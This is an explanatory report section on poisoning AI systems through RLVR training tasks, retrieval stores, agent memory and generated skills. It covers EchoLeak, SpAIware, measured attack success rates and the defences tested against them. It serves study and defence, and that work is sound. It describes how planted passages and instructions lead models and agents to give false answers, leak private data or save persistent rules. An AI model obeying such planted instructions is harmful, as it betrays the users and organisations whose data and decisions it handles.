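For some tasks, a developer can do without raters and judges. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these checks as its training signal. Sanderson and colleagues left such training out of their experiments because it has no preference labels for an attacker to swap. Including an instruction to award full marks in an answer also has no effect on a program that only compares two numbers.

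The protection covers only what the program checks. Many questions have answers too varied for a simple comparison, so developers again use an LLM to judge whether an answer matches the reference. Zhao and colleagues saw training of this kind collapse, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Someone with write access could also change the stored reference answers and tests.

An attacker can also plant training tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added 200 tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, about 2% on average, without altering the program that checked the answers. When the trigger was present, the five trained models gave harmful responses 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 9% to 25% before training. They scored about as well on ordinary tasks as models trained on clean data.

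## How does a planted document in a retrieval store affect later answers?

A document planted in a retrieval store can affect answers as soon as the application indexes it, whereas planted training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. The document can take effect sooner because the application adds it to the model's prompt. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a model answer from recent or private material that its training data didn't include.

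### From document to prompt

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, describe the stages of a typical RAG system:

1. Splitting. Software cuts each document into chunks. Nie and colleagues tested sizes from 128 to 512 characters.
2. Embedding. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Chunks about similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system embeds the question too.
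3. Ranking. The system compares the question's embedding with those of the chunks and keeps the closest matches.
4. Reranking. In many systems, a second model reads the question together with each remaining chunk and moves the ones that best answer it to the top.
5. Answering. The application places the top few chunks in the prompt beside the question, and the LLM writes a reply.

A common measure for the ranking step is cosine similarity:

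$$\text{sim}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Here q is the question's embedding and c is the chunk's. The numerator is their dot product, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The denominator is the product of their lengths. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a customer of the travel company asks when a refund will arrive, and the question's embedding is (4, 3), which has length 5.

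| Document | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long refunds take | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 |
| How to cancel a booking | (5, 0) | 20 | 0.80 |
| Baggage allowances | (0, 10) | 30 | 0.60 |

For the first document, the dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives 0.96. A system that fetches two documents by cosine similarity would choose the pages on refunds and cancellations. Some systems rank by the dot product alone, which would put the baggage page first because its embedding is long. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that systems using the dot product were easier to poison, probably because this measure gives an attacker more ways to raise a passage's score.

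This process does not check who wrote a passage or whether it is true. The customer's ticket with the planted sentence would rank well for questions about refunds because it is about a refund.

### The passage must be retrieved, and the model must act on it

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack on retrieval stores. The researchers chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer for each, then added five false passages per question to a collection of 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. In their main test, the attacker could not see the collection, the retrieval software or the model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions with both Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4. With PaLM 2, the attack success rate was 99% on a collection of 5.2 million texts and 91% on one of 8.8 million.

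According to Zou and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted passage for the question and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Some of the other kinds of planted text they tried on the first collection met only one of these conditions.

| Planted text | Share of planted passages retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, with no answer | 100% | 3% |
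| Text optimised only to sway the model | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false passage not adapted for retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% |

In the first row, the system always retrieved the planted text, but the text gave the model no reason to answer wrongly. In the second, the planted text never reached the model. The 2% in that row presumably shows how often the model gives the attacker's answer by chance, so 3% is hardly an effect. A defender can therefore stop an attack by keeping the planted text out of the prompt or by getting the model to disregard it.

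Five planted passages among 2.7 million can dominate the retrieved results because most of the others are irrelevant to the question, and a planted passage competes only with those close to it. The system in this experiment placed five passages in the prompt, and planted ones filled 96% of those places. The prompt therefore usually contained five passages that agreed with one another and none that contradicted them.

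### Larger collections and longer pipelines

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark supports this. They tested 13 attacks on five standard collections, then expanded each collection twice with more texts containing the correct answers. The results below are for PoisonedRAG on the same Wikipedia questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

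| Collection | Planted passages retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| Medium expansion | 48% | 11% | 65% |
| Large expansion | 19% | 3% | 89% |

Even the first figure is well below the original 97%, a gap Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to the use of a different model. The rest of the fall is due to the added correct texts, which pushed many of the planted passages out of the top five and weakened the ones that remained. In the medium expansion, the system still retrieved 48% of the planted passages, the same share as for the unadapted false passages in Zou and colleagues' experiment. However, the planted passages succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 69% in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but the other passages in the prompt probably explain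 much of the difference. In the original collection, the system retrieved only one correct passage for most questions, and the rest of the prompt was largely irrelevant text.

A large store is therefore not necessarily safe. Poisoning the answer to a question is hard when many documents answer it and much easier when only one page does, however many other pages the store holds. Company knowledge bases often have only one page that answers a given question, because the people who maintain them try to avoid stating the same policy in several places. Retrieving more passages per question doesn't solve the problem. On the original Wikipedia collection, it mostly added irrelevant text, and the attacks remained effective.

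Some attacks also need fewer passages to succeed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* introduced one, CorruptRAG, designed to make each planted text more effective. In the benchmark, one version succeeded 88% of the time on the original collection, 50% on the medium expansion and 20% on the large one.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ten models current in early 2025. All were vulnerable, but Claude resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. This suggests that the second condition depends heavily on the model, and that results from an older model may be a poor guide to a newer one.

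The experiments above skip some of the stages in a commercial system. Nie and colleagues compared attacks on a simple retriever with attacks on a full pipeline that split documents and reranked the results. With GPT-4o and the Wikipedia questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. The success rates of two newer attacks fell from 90% to 15% and from 94% to 32%.

Nie and colleagues give two reasons. Splitting a document can separate the part that resembles the question from the part that contains the false answer. Rerankers also score passages higher when they answer the question clearly, and text written to score well on embeddings may not do so. Splitting may matter less for PoisonedRAG as Zou and colleagues originally tested it, because the false statements in their passages were only about 30 words long and would often fit in a single chunk.

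Splitting and reranking no longer protected the pipeline once Nie and colleagues adapted an attack to them. The attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time across six models and three collections. The researchers assumed the attacker had no access to the target's models but could practise on similar public ones. Using smaller chunks of 128 characters lowered the success rate to between 80% and 86%, and embedding the whole document before splitting it lowered the rate further, to between 70% and 77% at the same chunk size. An ordinary pipeline may therefore stop a careless attacker, but a developer can't count on it to stop one who knows how such pipelines work.

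Zhang and colleagues found that attacks were also less effective in chats of several turns, where the system rewrote each question using the earlier messages before searching. The planted passages matched the question's original wording, so they no longer ranked as well. Systems that searched only when the model seemed to need more information were harder to attack too, because they sometimes didn't search the store at all.

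### False statements and embedded instructions

A planted passage can mislead a model with an instruction or a false statement. In the travel company's store, one document might tell the assistant to approve a refund, which is an indirect prompt injection. Another might state, as if it were company policy, that refunds of this kind need no approval. The second document contains no command, and an assistant that repeats its claim is following the developer's instruction to answer from the retrieved documents.

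The second document contains no instructions, so training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text does not help, and a filter that scans for commands will miss it. Zou and colleagues made this point about their own attack, noting that earlier detectors had caught injected instructions reliably and with few false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences against both kinds of text. The last two columns show the attack success rate on the original Wikipedia collection. The false statements come from PoisonedRAG.

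| Defence | How it works | False statements | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 94% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes passages with improbable wording | 60% | 94% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the passages support its answer | 57% | 41% |
| AstuteRAG | Combines the passages with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 42% |
| RobustRAG | Processes passages separately and combines the results | 31% | 28% |
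| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious groups of passages, then resolves conflicts | 5% | 3% |

Planted instructions were more effective than planted false statements against an undefended system. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG cut the instructions' success by more than half but barely affected the false statements. This is probably because a model that has to justify its answer can reject a command that contains no evidence for that answer, whereas a false statement looks like evidence.

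RobustRAG and TrustRAG don't depend on that difference, and they worked about equally well against both. TrustRAG looks for groups of passages with similar embeddings, and five planted passages about the same question probably form an obvious group. It may work this well only against attacks that plant several similar texts. When Nie and colleagues ran TrustRAG against their adapted attack, with GPT-4o and the same set of questions, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. None of the four defences they tried brought the rate below 65% on any model or collection.

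A false statement in a planted document can corrupt answers on its subject and any actions that depend on those answers, such as issuing a refund. An instruction in the document can instead direct the model to do something unrelated to the user's question, such as sending out private data.

### Altering the question as well as the store

An attacker who plants passages usually has to guess what people will ask. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can also add text to every question before it reaches the system, for example through a compromised browser plugin or server. This attacker wants the system to give one chosen wrong answer, whatever the user asks.

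They tested eight open-weight models and planted five passages. On the Wikipedia questions, the combined attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. That was 4 to 16 percentage points above PoisonedRAG for seven of the models. PoisonedRAG already succeeded 100% of the time on the eighth. The improvement was 5 to 12 points on a collection of web documents and at most 7 on a third collection, where PoisonedRAG already succeeded at least 90% of the time.

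The attack failed when the system didn't retrieve the planted passages or when other text diluted them. On the web documents, one planted passage gave a success rate of about 30%, and one model's rate fell from 97% to 82% when the system retrieved ten passages instead of five. Some models outside the main comparison refused to answer.

The percentages are for attackers with very different access. Somebody who can rewrite every user's question has already broken into part of the application and could do serious harm without touching the store. Wang and colleagues also deliberately left out common precautions, such as marking retrieved text as untrusted in the prompt. A user who asks about baggage and receives the name of a film director is likely to notice. The study shows that the two kinds of access reinforce each other, but it provides little evidence about the risk from an outsider who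 can only submit a document.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The clearest case in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker plant an instruction by email. Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails, files and chats, so anyone who can email an employee can add text to the material it searches. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs, which named the flaw, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data.

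The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that Copilot fetched a malicious email through its normal retrieval process and followed the instructions hidden in it. The victim did not have to click on anything. The attack also got past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.

Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page says the attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the user's chat history, documents Copilot had fetched from the organisation's systems, and the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot's default settings probably left most organisations that used it at risk. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

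Researchers showed that the EchoLeak attack worked on a widely used product. Microsoft finalised a patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected.

EchoLeak only required Copilot to retrieve the email and follow its instructions once. Unlike the planted documents in the experiments on false answers, the email didn't have to outnumber or contradict correct passages, because its purpose wasn't to change the answer to a factual question. Adding accurate documents to a store makes false answers less likely, but it protects much less against planted instructions.

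After one Copilot flaw was fixed, Microsoft's June 2026 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, described another that let an outsider obtain information through command injection. The term "command injection" alone doesn't show that a retrieved document was involved.

### When deleting the document is enough

Indexing a document does not change the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues stress that their attack poisons neither the LLM's training data nor the retriever's. The travel company can therefore end the effect by deleting the document and its chunks from the index, if it can find them.

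Deleting a planted document doesn't undo its effect if its false content has already spread elsewhere, such as into training data. Suppose the assistant drafted a reply based on the false refund policy, and a member of staff who didn't know the real policy approved it. If the company later fine-tunes a model on approved replies, the new model may state the false policy even after the document is removed from the index. Airbnb's support system uses the same stream of cases to update its knowledge base and retrain its models, so a single case could affect both.

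The assistant could also repeat the false policy in a help article that then enters the store. The store would now hold two passages that agree on the false policy, although the attacker planted only one, and the ratio of false to correct passages would rise. Deleting the customer's ticket would not remove the article or any memory note, summary or other derived artefact that repeats the claim.

The experiments on retrieval stores measure only the model's answer, not how often a false answer is later copied or used for training. That depends on what each application saves and who checks it. A company that records which passages each answer used can trace the answers a planted document may have influenced. Without that record, it can delete the document but can't tell which saved answers came from it.

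## How do injected instructions persist in an agent's memory and learned skills?

An agent's memory holds notes that the agent wrote itself, unlike a retrieval store, which mostly holds documents that people wrote. As with the travel company's refund rule, a note may not show that its content came from an outsider. In ChatGPT, the model uses a memory tool and decides during the conversation what to save. Other applications use a separate memory manager, such as the open-source Mem0, which reads the conversation and extracts whatever seems worth keeping. In a later session, the application may put every note in the prompt, fetch the notes most similar to the user's question, or have another model pick the relevant ones.

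### Writing, retrieval and use

Planted content has an effect only if the assistant writes it to memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. The chance of an effect in a given later session is

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

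| | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | Effect in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95% | 20% | 25% | 4.75% |
| Assistant B | 40% | 90% | 75% | 27% |

The attack is nearly six times as likely to affect a later session with assistant B as with assistant A, although A appears more than twice as vulnerable if only the first step is measured.

A small risk per session can add up. Once assistant A has saved the note, each later session has a 5% chance of going wrong. Over 20 independent sessions, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%. Real sessions aren't independent, because the application may never retrieve the note for a user who never raises the subject.

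Multiplying rates from different experiments is also risky, so a reliable estimate has to follow the same planted text from start to finish. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested four published attacks on four memory systems and found that the steps interfere with one another. Changes meant to make the planted text easier to retrieve cut the write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also rewrote the text as they saved it, which cut the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

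### Five memory systems compared

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source memory systems on sequences of tasks from office work, travel, banking and Slack, with a new session for each task. In the main test, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna worked through 3 to 35 tasks of the same kind. One tool result in the first task contained a planted instruction, and the attacker did nothing after that.

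| Memory system | What it stores | Written | Retrieved in later sessions | Used when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | Layers of memory | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
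| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

The retrieval column covers every later session, including those in runs where the system never saved the instruction, so multiplying it by the next column gives the share of later tasks affected.

Graphiti and A-MEM saved the instruction almost equally often, but it affected nearly three times as many later tasks with A-MEM. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which left out the instruction. Mem0 filters earlier, using a model to extract facts from each session, and in about 40% of runs those facts contained no part of the instruction.

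The last two columns show that with Letta, the instruction affected 15.3% of tasks and 16.7% of runs, so it seems to have affected most of the later tasks in a few runs and none in the rest. With Graphiti, it affected half as many tasks, spread over more runs.

Yang and colleagues then used software to revise the planted text for each memory system. The share of later tasks affected rose in all five systems, to between 9% and 46%. Write rates hardly changed except in Mem0, where the rate rose to 77.4%. Letta's largest change was in the last step, where the use rate rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

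These runs also show why tests should continue after the first session. With A-MEM and the revised text, the agent carried out the instruction in 19% of the sessions where it first read that instruction, but in 44% of later tasks.

A memory system can also copy an injected instruction. When an agent retrieves the instruction and acts on it, the system records what the agent did, and the new record may contain the instruction. With A-MEM and the original text, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such copy, and 8% retrieved only copies, so deleting the first planted note would not have helped in that 8%.

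### How long the effect lasts

Yang and colleagues also ran sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four kinds of task. For four of the memory systems, the instruction affected fewer tasks over time. Letta was the exception, with about 15% of tasks affected throughout. This is probably because Letta includes a small core memory in every prompt, so an instruction stored there appears whether or not it matches the user's request.

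The researchers then filled the memory with around 50 ordinary conversations before planting the instruction. This made a large difference.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
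| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |

Letta saved the instruction in 96% of runs, but it affected no later task. The researchers suggest that the older notes had already shaped what Letta promoted to its core memory. Experiments that start with an empty memory, as many do, probably overstate the risk to someone who has used an assistant for months. Some risk remains, though. With Memora, the instruction affected only one task in 19 but nearly half of all runs at some point.

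Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, studied how injected instructions persist in Claude Code and OpenClaw, two harnesses (software that manages a model's tools, memory and sessions). Both ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results don't describe Anthropic's models. The injected rule told the agent to disclose private information during a later office task. On average, Claude Code saved the rule to memory 66.9% of the time and OpenClaw 73.7%. In a new session, Claude Code followed the rule 81.7% of the time and OpenClaw 55.5%. These later rates presumably cover only sessions that began with the rule in memory, since Claude Code followed the rule at a higher rate than it saved it.

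Huang and colleagues tested whether ordinary use would displace the rule by having the agents answer questions about harmless documents before the office task. They ran this test on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Later task | Claude Code, no harmless use | After five rounds | OpenClaw, no harmless use | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Email | 93.3% | 86.7% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
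| Shared document | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Form | 86.7% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

All eight rates were lower after five rounds than at the start, although the researchers report no consistent decline because some rates rose between measurements. The average fell from 80% to 73% after one round, 70% after three and 67% after five. Each rate seems to come from 30 trials, so one trial changes it by 3.3 points, and only the larger falls mean much individually. The rule clearly survives a few rounds of harmless use, but the results with 50 earlier conversations suggest that the rates could fall much further over a longer history.

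### Six models that read a planted document

The comparison of memory systems used mainly one model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) compared six models, using 700 documents, each paired with a false memory to plant. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave. In the other 200, it was meant to change how an agent uses its tools.

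They measured the steps separately. For the later sessions, they put the false memory into the store themselves, so that they would have enough cases to study even when a model rarely saved such memories. The table gives write rates where the model controls its own memory tool, and use rates for later requests on a related subject.

| Model | Preference or belief: written | Used when retrieved | Agent action: written | Used when retrieved |
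|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false preference and then acted on about half of those it retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved memories that would change an agent's actions, but it followed 60% of them once they were in memory. It therefore resisted mostly at the saving step, and would be much less resistant to a false memory that was added some other way.

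The subject of the later request mattered more than the choice of model. When the request was related to the false memory, a model that selected relevant notes retrieved the memory 90% to 98% of the time. For unrelated requests, it retrieved the memory 3% to 18% of the time, and the assistants seldom used it. Over all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and at most 1% of unrelated ones. For agent actions, it succeeded 3% to 66% of the time when the request was related and 0% to 5% when it was not.

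These rates also depend on the application and the attack. When a separate manager wrote the memories, the write rate fell for every model, and for GPT-5.5 it fell from 99.8% to 75.0% on preferences and beliefs. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when it received documents and memory tools styled after Claude's or Gemini's application. An earlier published attack got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2% of the same memories.

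Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. The researchers picked these examples from attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so the results confirm that the attack can work on real products but don't show how often it would succeed in general. They also tested only whether the assistants saved the false memory.

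### Warnings and detectors

MemoryDojo does not test defences, but Pulipaka and colleagues tested several. One was a plain warning in the system message that told the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside documents. It did little for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which still saved around 95% of false preferences. The table shows two stronger versions. In one, software repeatedly revised the warning to make it more effective. The other combined the plain warning with markers around all outside text. The second figure in each pair is for an attack adapted to the defence.

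| Model | No defence | Revised warning | Plain warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

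Either defence would have been enough for Claude and Gemini. For the others, the better defence varied by model. On Kimi, the revised warning looked far safer before the attacker adapted. The warnings didn't stop the assistants from saving memories when users asked them to.

A warning in the prompt needs to stop an agent from saving an injected rule, because it is much less useful once the rule is in memory. In their calendar test, Huang and colleagues added a reminder before and after each user request. It told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and in later sessions to ask before disclosing anything because of a saved rule. With images and PDF files, the rate at which agents saved the injected rule fell from between 50% and 83% to below 7%. With plain text, it fell only to 84% on Claude Code and 67% on OpenClaw. Agents followed a rule already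 in memory about 97% of the time with or without the reminder. Zang and colleagues tried eight defences against their own attack, and it still succeeded 41% to 66% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues also looked for signs of an attack inside the model. They trained probes, like those Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion, to tell documents with a planted memory from clean ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen document with a planted memory higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

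This is a good result, but a company can't tell from an AUROC score how many false alarms it would get. Suppose a probe catches 95% of planted documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and 10 documents in 10,000 are planted. The probe would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activations, which a company that uses a model through an API doesn't have. Probes trained on one model worked moderately well on others, with scores of 0.74 to 0.85, but only after the researchers mathematically aligned the two models' activations.

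### How an agent turns past work into skills

Some agents also save what they learn as skills. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task, often a text file with a name, a description of when to use it, the steps to follow and sometimes code. People write many skills by hand, but newer systems generate them from trajectories:

1. The system collects records of what agents did on past tasks.
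2. A model reads the records and writes a general procedure, leaving out the details of each case.
3. The system saves the procedure in a skill library, separate from the records.
4. When a new task arrives, a router (often another model) picks the skills that seem to fit, and the application adds them to the prompt.

Unlike fine-tuning on trajectories, this process doesn't change the model's weights. A skill has more authority in the prompt than a retrieved document because the application presents it as the way to do the job. If several of the travel company's past cases show an agent approving a certain refund without checks, the system might write that behavior into a skill that every agent uses.

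In *SkillJack*, a report from a security laboratory at Tencent, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 65 poisoned trajectories to SkillX, a system that extracts skills from records of completed tasks. An LLM judge flagged 98.5% of the trajectories as malicious, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them. A company that checks its skills but not the trajectories behind them could therefore miss most of an attack.

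Part of that fall may be harmless, because SkillX produced about four skills from each trajectory and some may contain only the benign parts of the task. Ying and colleagues say they did not isolate the cause. In a smaller test, the judge flagged 11 of 30 skills when given only their content and 3 of 30 when also given their names and descriptions, so some of the difference comes from how a system presents a skill to the judge.

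### Deleting the records but keeping the skill

The report's main finding on persistence is that 80% of the effects remained after the researchers deleted the poisoned trajectories. Across 25 tasks, the skills triggered a violation in 10 before the deletion and in 8 afterwards. It is plausible that the effect survives, because the skill library is stored separately and deleting the trajectories doesn't change it. The difference of two tasks may therefore be chance, and 80% is not a precise estimate.

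Ying and colleagues counted a "violation" whenever the router picked a skill that their detectors classed as breaking a policy. No agent carried out the harmful action on a real service, and one underlying model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, did all the extraction, routing and judging. This proxy could overstate the danger, since an agent might not follow the skill, or understate it, since the judge misses many bad skills. In a small extra check, the model wrote code containing a dangerous command for three of four poisoned tasks, but the researchers did not run the code against live services.

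In a larger routing test, the router picked a violating skill for 56.2% of 32 tasks related to the attack and for 20% of 15 ordinary tasks. A company with a mostly clean library would presumably see lower rates, because 305 of the 356 skills in the test library came from malicious trajectories.

The results from the second system, Anything2Skill, were weaker in several respects. It produced skills from only 27 of the 65 poisoned trajectories when it read them as documents, and from 7 when it read them as conversations. It produced none from the openly malicious documents. The judge flagged all the source trajectories and 44.4% of the skills extracted from those read as documents, a much smaller drop in the share flagged than with SkillX.

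Tasks related to the attack triggered a violation 89.2% of the time on this system, compared with 56.2% on SkillX. The 89.2% mostly reflects a lack of better skills to retrieve, because the researchers searched a collection of just 30 skills, all from poisoned trajectories. The same search also returned a malicious skill for 95% of ordinary tasks. Ying and colleagues report the deletion test only for SkillX.

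In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Ant Group and several universities, studied the first part of the process in more depth. They put three poisoned records in each batch of 30 and checked whether the planted behaviour appeared in the resulting skill. It did in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%) on SkillClaw, which learns from the sessions of many users, and in 369 of 600 (61.5%) on Trace2Skill, which analyses successes and failures separately before combining the lessons.

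Chen and colleagues' study is stronger evidence than SkillJack's that planted records can produce bad skills. They tested six models on SkillClaw, and the rate at which planted records produced bad skills ranged from 70% with GPT-5.4 to 100% with two others. They detected the planted behaviour with fixed rules rather than an LLM judge. However, they had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks, which might have caught some cases. They also examined only the text of the skills, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would select or follow them.

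One poisoned record usually wasn't enough to produce a bad skill. In batches of 30 records, one poisoned record succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21, and three in all 25. Three poisoned records in a batch of 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. These systems build skills from recurring patterns, so they tend to learn from several similar records rather than one odd one. This would usually protect the travel company from a single strange ticket, but a customer could get around it by sending three.

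Chen and colleagues therefore tried a rule that accepts a new pattern only if it comes from at least three users whose records aren't too similar. The rule blocked all 25 attacks from a single source and accepted the one legitimate example tested. An attacker with several convincing accounts might still get through.

### Attempts against real assistants

Researchers have shown since 2024 that memory attacks work on commercial products. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a website to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. The macOS app then sent everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server, including in new conversations. When Rehberger first reported in May 2024 that websites could plant memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than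 a security problem. After he showed that the planted memory could steal data, OpenAI blocked the route by which the data left the app. At the time of the post, a website could still write false memories.

Gemini had a protection that generally kept it from using sensitive tools, including memory, while it handled untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows that Rehberger could get around this protection if the user kept chatting after Gemini summarised a malicious document. Gemini then saved false personal details and repeated them when Rehberger asked. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. The attack requires the user to take part, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. In a later demonstration, Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that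 made it leak data before answering any question.

All three are demonstrations by researchers. The best evidence that other people are trying something similar comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security team spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts in which 31 companies tried to make an assistant remember them as a trusted source or recommend them in future. The links were often behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a link opened the user's assistant with the company's text already filled in.

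All the companies were real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website help explain why so many companies used them. The method resembles the pasted text that Greshake and colleagues described, because the assistant receives the request as the user's own message even though a company wrote it. An assistant that gives users' instructions priority over those from web pages therefore has no obvious reason to refuse.

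Microsoft's report is good evidence that companies want to influence assistants' memories and have started trying, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. It gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the recommendation, or how many later answers changed. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer worked. Its examples of damage, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

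### Is the model compromised if its weights don't change?

One view is that poisoning an agent's memory doesn't compromise the model. The same model serves millions of people, and a false note in one user's memory doesn't change it for anyone else. If the user deletes the note and any copies, the behaviour should stop without retraining. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, classes the technique in Microsoft's report as poisoning of an agent's context. Chen and colleagues likewise exclude model compromise from their study, although their attack changes the instructions that agents will follow.

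The opposing view considers the whole assistant that people use, including the model's memory, skills and tools. A planted rule can change how that assistant behaves for months. Ying and colleagues point out that agents which write their own skills improve without any change to the model's weights. If developers count a new skill as learning, then a malicious skill counts as learning too. In a shared library such as SkillClaw's, a malicious skill also reaches users who never saw the attacker's records.

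It seems most accurate to say that the agent is compromised, not the model. A company would have to repair the agent's notes and skills, because a clean copy of the model would still read the false ones. This distinction holds until the company fine-tunes a model on that agent's trajectories.

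## Can an injected instruction make an AI agent alter the training or release pipeline?

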